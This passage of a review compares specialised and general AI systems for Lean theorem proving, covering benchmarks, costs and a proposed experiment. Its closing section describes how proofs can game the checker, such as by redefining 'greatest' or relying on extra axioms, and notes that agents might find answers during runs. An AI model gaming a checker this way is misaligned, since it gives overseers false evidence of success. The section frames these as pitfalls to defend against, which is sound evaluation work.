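| With Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The provers scored 13 points apart on their own but almost the same with Gemini's help, so the choice of specialist mattered little. Varambally and colleagues didn't test Hilbert without a specialist. They cite another scaffold, Delta Prover, which reached 95.9% with only a general model but used up to 16,384 attempts per problem.

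In June 2026 a group that included several developers of Goedel-Prover-V2 introduced *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which uses no specialist model. One open general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, does both the planning and the proving. It writes a *blueprint*, a graph of definitions and lemmas that leads to the theorem, and separate runs of the model then work on the lemmas in parallel. A run that can't prove its lemma returns either a disproof or a report of where it got stuck, with suggestions for easier lemmas. The model uses these results to revise the whole blueprint, up to 16 times on PutnamBench, and keeps the lemmas it has already proved.

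One blueprint, for example, included the claim that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its list of binary digits. Lean's library lists the digits in reverse order, so the claim was false, and a run disproved it with the number 5. The next blueprint put the zero at the front. The model disproved at least one of its own lemmas on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems.

Goedel-Architect solved 75.6% of PutnamBench in one run per problem, compared with Hilbert's 70.0%. On a sample of 200 problems, Goedel-Architect solved 76.0%, while the same model with Lean tools but no blueprint solved 54.5% with 32 attempts per problem. Chung and colleagues didn't test Goedel-Architect with a dedicated prover, which might have improved it.

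Goedel-Architect failed to solve nine hard problems in 4 to 12 runs each, then solved all nine when the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied prose proofs. An expensive general model can provide the ideas while a cheaper general model writes the Lean code.

### AIProver

The best evidence that specialised training can still help a strong general model comes from *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, October 2026), which describes a system for translating research mathematics into Lean. The system is built from Leanstral 1.5, Mistral's open model for Lean. It can work alone or assist a general coding agent. When it assists, it writes the Lean code and searches for proofs, while the agent plans, splits up hard problems and checks that each file states the right theorem.

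The test set of the LoCoBench benchmark contains 771 theorems with prose proofs. 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older formal language, and 71 come from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic related to complexity theory. None had a public Lean version. The median proof is 708 words, about eight times as long as in ProofNet, an earlier benchmark.

A system has to write both the Lean statement and its proof. It solves a problem if at least one of four attempts compiles, has no gaps and states the right theorem. To check that the theorem is the right one, two language models each compare the Lean statement with the prose version and, where there is one, the Mizar original. Every comparison has to succeed.

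The last column of the table is the total cost, including failed attempts, divided by the number of problems solved. It is calculated from the paper's figures. OpenGauss is a scaffold from Math Inc.

| System | Compiles | Solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% | $0.32 | $3.50 |
| Claude Code alone | 92.2% | 41.9% | $0.81 | $7.70 |
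| Claude Code with OpenGauss | 99.0% | 54.3% | $1.80 | $13.30 |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 72.5% | $2.03 | $11.20 |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% | $1.55 | $7.80 |
| Codex alone | 97.0% | 34.1% | $0.53 | $6.20 |
| Codex with OpenGauss | 98.8% | 41.9% | $1.05 | $10.00 |
| Codex with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 44.5% | $1.08 | $9.70 |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% | $0.85 | $5.40 |

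The "solved" column counts only complete proofs. Most failures were files that compiled but stated the wrong theorem.

### How AIProver learned

Jana and colleagues improved AIProver's scaffold and its weights in turn. To improve the scaffold, they had Claude Opus 5 rewrite its code:

1. A search program picks an earlier scaffold to modify.
2. Claude reads a record of which past changes helped and which didn't, then rewrites the scaffold.
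3. AIProver's model attempts 300 training problems with the new scaffold, and each attempt earns a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The program accepts the scaffold if its average reward is the highest so far. It records rejected scaffolds too, so that Claude can avoid repeating their mistakes.

In step 1, the program picks the accepted scaffold h with the highest value of

$$1-\min\left(1,\frac{f^*-f(h)}{3\sigma}\right)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+t)}{1+k(h)}}$$

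Here f(h) is scaffold h's average reward, f* is the best average so far, and σ is the typical random error in these averages, 0.024. t is the round number, and k counts earlier modifications of h, with successful ones counting twice. c starts at 0.9 and rises after failures. Suppose that in round 10, with c at 0.9, the best scaffold has had three unsuccessful modifications and scores 1.70. A scaffold with no modifications yet and an average 0.036 lower scores 1.89, so the program tries that one next.

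The reward is higher for an unfinished proof of the right theorem (0.50) than for a complete proof of an unrelated one (0.30). An ordinary pass-or-fail reward from Lean would give full marks to the complete proof of the unrelated theorem.

The final scaffold stops the model from searching the library endlessly before it has written a theorem. When the model tries to finish, the scaffold returns any compiler errors and flags statements that automatic tactics can prove immediately, since these usually leave out something important. It also shows the model its Lean statement next to the original theorem for a last check.

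After each round of scaffold changes, reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights while the model worked inside the new scaffold. The table shows how much each stage added when AIProver worked alone.

| | Compiles | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 with its usual tools | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| With AIProver's starting scaffold | 57.6% | 15.7% |
| With an evolved scaffold | 84.4% | 22.6% |
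| After further training and more changes to the scaffold | 94.8% | 36.7% |

The last stage added 14 points, the largest gain. Training probably accounts for much of it, but the scaffold was also changing, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### How much did the specialist add?

The rise from 41.9% to 79.8% overstates what AIProver's training contributed to Claude Code. On their own, Claude Code and Codex had no Lean checker and no copy of Mathlib, so part of the gain comes from having Lean. AIProver beat Numina-Lean-Agent, which also gives the agent Lean tools, by 7 points with Claude Code and 18 with Codex. With Claude Code, almost none of that lead came from the logic and foundations problems that make up most of the test, where AIProver scored 70.7% and Numina-Lean-Agent 70.1%.

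Even these smaller leads may not measure how much a specialist adds. The paper's cost accounts list Numina-Lean-Agent among the systems that ran Leanstral 1.5. If that is correct, it had a specialist too. AIProver's instructions also require the coding agent to check the meaning of every theorem, which the benchmark rewards. A general model with the same instructions might have done better than Numina-Lean-Agent.

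AIProver may also have trained on material close to the test. Jana and colleagues say the test theorems come from different Mizar articles than the training theorems, but their description of the selection suggests otherwise. In set theory, the 100 test theorems came from all 14 available articles, and the other 555 theorems went into the training data.

The coding agents ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026, and stronger models have come out since. AIProver's lead over Numina-Lean-Agent was smaller with the stronger agent, so the lead could shrink further with newer models. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

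AIProver looks like good value. It nearly doubled the cost of each Claude Code attempt but also nearly doubled the number of problems solved, so the cost per solved problem barely changed. With Codex, the cost per solved problem fell.

### Price per solved problem

PutnamBench allows a rough comparison of prices across more systems.

| System | Kind of model | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
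|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, one run | General, open | 508 | $0.58 |
| Goedel-Architect, four runs with prose proofs | General, open | 597 | $1.65 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Dedicated, open | 587 | About $4.60 |
| Minimal agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | General | About 368 | $23 |
| Aleph, December 2025 | Fine-tuned, in a larger system | 637 | $54, not counting failures |

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports a cost of about $4 per problem. If that figure includes the problems it failed to solve, the cost per solved problem is $4.60. Leanstral relies on long attempts. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 problems when each attempt could use 50,000 tokens, and 587 when each could use 4 million.

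The cheapest system in the table, Goedel-Architect, uses a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a low price doesn't require a specialist. But this doesn't show that general training saves money. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the specialist Leanstral are both cheap largely because they use only a small part of their weights for each token, about 13 billion and 6 billion respectively.

These averages also depend on how many hard problems a system solves. According to Logical Intelligence, the 137 problems that Aleph solved only in its second run cost $168 each, compared with about $23 for the first 500.

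Some dedicated provers are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents models with 4 and 32 billion weights. The smaller model's weights take up about 8 gigabytes of memory and fit on a gaming graphics card. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 86.1% of miniF2F, more than the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

Leanstral is harder to run at home because the computer has to store all of its weights, even though each token uses only a small fraction of them. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* gives the total as 119 billion. For each evaluation, the AIProver team reserved two data-centre processors for three days, a reservation it valued at $991.

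### Who needs cheap proofs?

A mathematician with one important lemma can afford to spend $100 on it. Price matters more to people who need thousands or millions of proofs.

Software verification is one example, because even a short program can have many properties worth proving. Mistral AI used Leanstral to look for bugs in 57 code repositories. A separate tool translated the code from Rust, a programming language, into Lean. Leanstral then inferred the code's likely purpose and wrote properties that it should satisfy. It made four attempts to prove each property and, if they failed, four attempts to disprove it. This flagged 47 violations, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, including 5 previously unreported ones. One bug occurred when the program added 1 to the largest number it could store, which caused a crash or a wrong result. Because most of the flagged violations were false alarms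 and each property could take up to eight attempts, this kind of search would be hard to justify if proofs were expensive.

*Large formalisation projects* are another. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 6 billion output tokens, according to Jana and colleagues. At Claude Opus 5's public price of $25 per million, that would cost $150,000, though Anthropic's own costs were probably different. In a test based on real contributions to a separate project to formalise the same theorem, Leanstral completed 43.2% of the tasks in eight attempts, at a seventh of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 39.6%.

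*Training* needs the most proofs. Leang and colleagues trained Pythagoras-Prover on about 800,000 examples that Lean had checked. Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote the proofs, making two attempts at each statement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged $0.56 per problem on ProofBench. At that price, 800,000 proofs from Sonnet would cost about $450,000, although many of the training problems were easier than ProofBench's.

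Cheap provers can also check other models' answers. The usual method is to try to prove each candidate answer to a problem separately. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, trained provers with 1.7 and 4 billion weights to consider all the candidates at once. These provers matched the accuracy of the usual method with about a sixth of the tokens. Checking several candidates can also reveal bad translations into Lean, because if a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two, the formal statement must be wrong.

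### Could cheap general models do this too?

Cheap general models may take over much of this work. Goedel-Architect already solves PutnamBench problems for less than Leanstral does, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 99% of ProofBench at an average of $0.23 per problem. Small dedicated provers didn't do especially well for their cost in the University of Washington's tests.

General models have also become very good at verifying software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a scaffold from Amazon that uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without further training. EasyProver proved or disproved 597 of 600 software verification conditions. In an earlier test cited in the paper, dedicated provers managed 2% to 3% of these conditions and general models less than 2%.

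EasyProver isn't necessarily cheap, since its hardest proofs used more than 300 copies of the agent. It also proved only 52.7% of a new set of harder statements about translated Rust programs, in 30 minutes each. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using these statements to train other models, but haven't tried it.

There is some evidence that cheap general models still struggle with research mathematics. Jana and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash translate about 39,000 Mizar theorems into Lean as training data for AIProver. Only 24% of the results compiled, and at most 12% were correct translations. But the model had only one chance to correct each failure, and it had no scaffold like Goedel-Architect's, which greatly raised its PutnamBench score. Nobody has published a test of Goedel-Architect on LoCoBench.

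The smallest provers may stay useful for longer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so someone who wants to prove simple statements offline still has a reason to use a 4-billion-weight specialist. But even the 32-billion-weight Pythagoras-Prover solved only 93 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. When Leang and colleagues altered the miniF2F problems, its accuracy fell, as did that of every other model they tested.

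## What experiment would tell the two approaches apart?

The specialised and general systems compared so far also differed in starting model, size, age and budget. AIProver's developers measured what further training added to their prover, but didn't train another copy of the same model on many subjects with the same amount of computing. A cleaner test would train one copy of a model only on mathematics and another on many subjects, then compare them on new problems. Several groups have run parts of this experiment, mostly with small models and questions that require a final answer rather than a proof.

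### The design

1. Choose a general base model and make two copies.
2. Give both copies the same amount of further computing. The mathematics copy trains only on mathematics, including Lean. The broad copy trains on mathematics, code, science and ordinary text, with enough Lean to write valid proofs.
3. Give both the same scaffold, tools and budget per problem.
4. Test them on problems that people wrote after the training ended, in several fields. State some problems twice, with Mathlib's definitions and with new ones, as *TaoBench* does.
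5. Publish the share of problems solved at each level of spending.
6. Repeat the experiment with base models of several sizes.

If both copies are trained with the same amount of computing, the broad copy is trained on less mathematics. This is the right main comparison because a developer with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off. But if the broad copy does worse, the other subjects may have hurt its performance, or it may have needed more mathematics. A third copy, trained only on the mathematical part of the mixture, would help separate these explanations. If the broad copy does better than the third copy, the other subjects helped.

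The mathematics copy could also run out of new data. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), each model trained on 10 billion tokens, but the mathematical collection had only 277 million, so the runs with the most mathematics repeated it up to about 36 times. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that models trained on fewer than 30 billion tokens learned music data best when it made up 10% of the mixture. At 200 billion tokens, the best share was 2% to 5%, because larger shares repeated the data enough to cause overfitting. If the mathematics copy lost for this reason, the result would show that it had too little data, not that specialising is a bad idea.

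The broad mixture must also be balanced carefully. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) describes using specialists in several skills to teach one model. At all three sizes tested, the model gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage, because feedback about following instructions dominated its training. Reducing that feedback produced most of the improvement. Both approaches should also train on mathematics of the same difficulty. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

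Each copy should try the problems in at least two scaffolds, because a single scaffold could suit one copy better than the other. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, added the same framework to two coding agents, both running GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework solved 100 of 100 software verification tasks through Codex and 70 through OpenCode.

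The problems must also be hard enough to separate the systems. Six of Lwin's setups solved all 100 tasks, so their scores couldn't be used to rank them. The test needs many problems too, because the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 14 percentage points with 50 problems and about 5 with 400.

### What each view predicts

| Question | If specialising helps | If breadth helps |
|---|---|---|
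| What happens as the base model grows? | The mathematics copy's lead holds or grows | Any lead shrinks or reverses |
| What happens with unfamiliar definitions? | The lead survives | The broad copy loses less and may overtake |
| What happens if more mathematics replaces the other subjects? | Proofs improve | Proofs get worse |

The two views differ on how much mathematics shares with other subjects, and whether one model has room for all of them. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* with a tiny network that memorises two phone books of 80,000 entries each. When the books were identical, continuing to train one network on both was always better. When they shared half their entries or none, and computing was limited, the best method was to use 20% to 40% of the computing for joint training and then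 split the network into two specialists. A network trained on both books throughout couldn't hold all the entries.

Mathematics presumably lies between these cases. It uses some of the same reasoning as programming and science, but a model gains little mathematical skill from memorising biographies. The answer may therefore depend on which other subjects are in the training mixture.

### Experiments that come close

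In *PRISM*, the study closest to the proposed design, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an 8-billion-weight model on different data mixtures, for about 27 billion further tokens each. In *Data Mixing Agent*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) continued training 3-billion-weight models on either mathematics alone or mathematics with general web text. Two reinforcement learning studies, *To Mix or To Merge* and *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, also allow a direct comparison between a mathematics specialist and a model trained on five subjects. Each row of the table uses a different set of mathematics tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

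| Study | Mathematics only | Mixture | Equal computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runwal and colleagues | 36.4% | 48.8% | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, first of three base models | 32.8% | 33.0% | No, the mixture used 2.2 times as much |
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 2025 AIME | 70.4% | 73.4% | No, the mixture used 2.1 times as much |
| *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, 2026 AIME, larger model | 39.9% | 47.2% | No, the mixture probably used more |

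Further training on mathematics raised the score of Runwal and colleagues' base model from 9.0% to 36.4%. Adding code to the training data raised the result to 45.0%, and adding science as well raised it to 48.8%. This is the best evidence that removing other subjects hurts performance. But even the "mathematics only" mixture contained general web text. The code and science data also included worked reasoning, so the model may have benefited from more reasoning of any kind rather than from those subjects in particular.

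Yang and colleagues' results are less favourable to breadth. With two of their three base models, the copies trained on mathematics alone and on the mixture scored within half a point of each other. With the third, the mathematics copy scored 2 points higher. The mixture needed about twice the computing to reach these scores. At equal computing, the mathematics copy would probably have been ahead, though its general abilities suffered. It averaged 41.4% on general tests, compared with 54.0% for the mixture. Together, the two studies suggest that code and science help mathematics more than ordinary web pages do.

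In both reinforcement learning studies, the mixed model trained on fewer mathematics problems than the specialist and still scored higher, so training in the other subjects evidently helped. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, the larger mixed model trained on 25,800 mathematics problems and the specialist on 38,400. However, the specialist was still improving when its training stopped, and it might have caught up with as much computing as the mixed model had. With the smaller base model, the two were nearly tied.

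*Maco-RL* (2026) counts computing time more carefully, although it concerns programming and other computer tasks. It compares one mixed model with three specialists and includes initial screening and restarted work in both totals. The totals were close, at 12,572 hours for the mixed model and 13,091 for the specialists. The mixed model averaged 68.4% and the specialists 64.3%. But the three specialists had to share their computing time, whereas a mathematics company could use all of its computing time on one specialist.

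None of these experiments shows clearly whether a mathematics specialist's lead grows with the size of the base model. The best evidence comes from other subjects. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on Portuguese web pages, using equal computing for the general and specialised versions. The specialists in law, medicine and accounting did better at every size. In law, the general version needed 1.6 times as many tokens as the specialist to reach its best result at the smallest size, and 4.3 times as many at the largest. The researchers had expected specialising to help large models less, because a large model has room for both general and specialised knowledge.

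That result may not carry over to mathematics. The tests were multiple-choice professional exams, which depend heavily on knowledge. The general version was also trained on unfiltered web pages instead of a mix of data chosen to teach reasoning.

Seto and colleagues found that larger models need more general training before it helps to split them into specialists. In one test, they trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 340 billion general tokens, then split it into 16 specialists and divided another 380 billion tokens among them. Each specialist had seen about half as many tokens as a general model trained on all 720 billion, yet the specialists predicted text 9.3% better on average across five specialised collections, including scientific papers and mathematics exercises. The result suggests that specialising should come late in training, although predicting text is very different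 from proving theorems.

The two copies should probably separate before reinforcement learning begins. Runwal and colleagues found that adding science during the earlier stage changed overall scores by 3 to 6 points, while changing the mixture during reinforcement learning changed them by less than 2.

A small version of the experiment would be affordable. The mixed run in *To Mix or To Merge* took about 10,000 hours on AI processors, which would cost $30,000 to $40,000 at $3 to $4 an hour. Running the experiment on a frontier model would cost far more, and only a few companies could do it.

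### Why one score isn't enough

Suppose the specialist succeeds on 5% of its attempts, at 1 cent each, and the generalist succeeds on 40%, at 50 cents each. With one attempt per problem, the generalist looks eight times better. But 50 cents buys 50 attempts from the specialist. If every problem is equally hard for it and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

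The same 5% could also come from a specialist that can never solve half the problems and succeeds on 10% of its attempts at the rest. With 50 attempts at each problem, it solves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.9^{50}\right) \approx 0.50$$

of them. The generalist may have limits too. If a fifth of the problems are beyond it, it must succeed on half of its attempts at the others to average 40%. The table shows the share of problems that each would solve.

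| Budget per problem | Specialist, all equally hard | Specialist, half beyond it | Generalist, all equally hard | Generalist, a fifth beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 40% | 33% | – | – |
| 50 cents | 92% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| $1 | 99% | 50% | 64% | 60% |
| $2 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 87% | 75% |
| $5 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 99% | 80% |

The two versions of the specialist have the same pass@1 and similar results at 10 cents, but at $1 one solves almost every problem and the other has levelled off at 50%. Both beat the generalist at 50 cents. At $1, the generalist overtakes the limited specialist, even if the generalist has limits too. More attempts can make up for a low success rate, and they get cheaper as computing does, but they don't help with problems the system can never solve. For hard problems, the level at which the curve flattens therefore matters more than where it starts.

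Researchers could find out which kind of specialist they have by running it 100 times on each problem, for $1. If every problem were equally hard, it would fail to solve only about 0.6% of them. If it fails to solve half, it probably can't solve those problems or would do so only very rarely.

Training can raise a real model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) without raising it when the model gets many attempts. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* reports that training improved the smaller model's pass@1 on two AIME contests by 4.5 to 6.9 points, but with 32 attempts per problem the original model did as well as the versions trained on several subjects. Cheng and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but a 32-billion-weight one never did. A comparison based only on pass@1 would not show whether the trained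 model keeps its advantage as attempts increase.

Lwin's results show why cost should be reported with each score. Claude Fable 5 solved 96 of the 100 verification tasks for $157 in Claude Code alone. With Lwin's framework, it solved all 100 but cost more than twice as much, at $350. With Numina-Lean-Agent, it solved 86 for $2,011, though under different rules about attempts.

### What can spoil the test

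*Leaked problems* usually cause scores to drop when researchers alter the problems, as Leang and colleagues did with miniF2F. A drop doesn't prove there was a leak, since an altered problem can also be harder. Writing the problems after training ends keeps them out of the training data, but an agent might still find the answers while it works. To guard against this, Lwin removes finished proofs from the agent's workspace, blocks internet access except to the model's provider, and compares each submission with the hidden reference proofs.

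*Wrong formal statements* are harder to notice. Warning signs include a surprisingly short proof, or a disproof of something that should be true. For *TaoBench*, GPT-5.1 translated 150 exercises into Mathlib's definitions and rejected any translation it judged unfaithful. Taylor and colleagues report that human experts then found problems with 33 of the remaining translations. Models do worse on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and Fowl (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, found that a model's Lean statements matched those of real research projects 30% of the time, and 39% after training on examples from such projects. Experts should therefore write or check every statement before either copy receives it.

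*Exploits of the checker* can leave the theorem looking unchanged. The greatest element of a set must belong to the set and be at least as large as everything else in it. In Lwin's example, a proof redefines "greatest" to mean only "belongs to the set", so Lean would accept 3 as the greatest whole number up to 10. A checker can catch this by comparing the full meaning of the submitted statement with that of the original.

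The experiment should also list the axioms each proof uses. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 verification tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 when Lwin allowed just Lean's three standard axioms. Some of the other 11 failures may not have been the model's fault, because some of the projects' existing lemmas already relied on other axioms.

Unreported attempts make a system look cheaper and more reliable than it is. Signs of them include a perfect score with no record of failures and a total bill far too large for the stated number of attempts. Researchers should fix the number of attempts in advance and publish every run. They should also record service failures, such as outages, separately from failed proofs. However, they shouldn't rerun only the failures, because that gives a system extra chances.

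*Human hints* appear in the logs as advice during a run or as changes to the scaffold after a failure. An operator gave the agent strategic guidance for one of Lwin's successes, a proof of roughly 28,600 lines about a system of logic. Lwin therefore labels the result as assisted and doesn't state a cost for a single attempt. For the two copies, the researchers should fix the prompts, scaffolds and budgets before the first test problem and keep them unchanged until the last.
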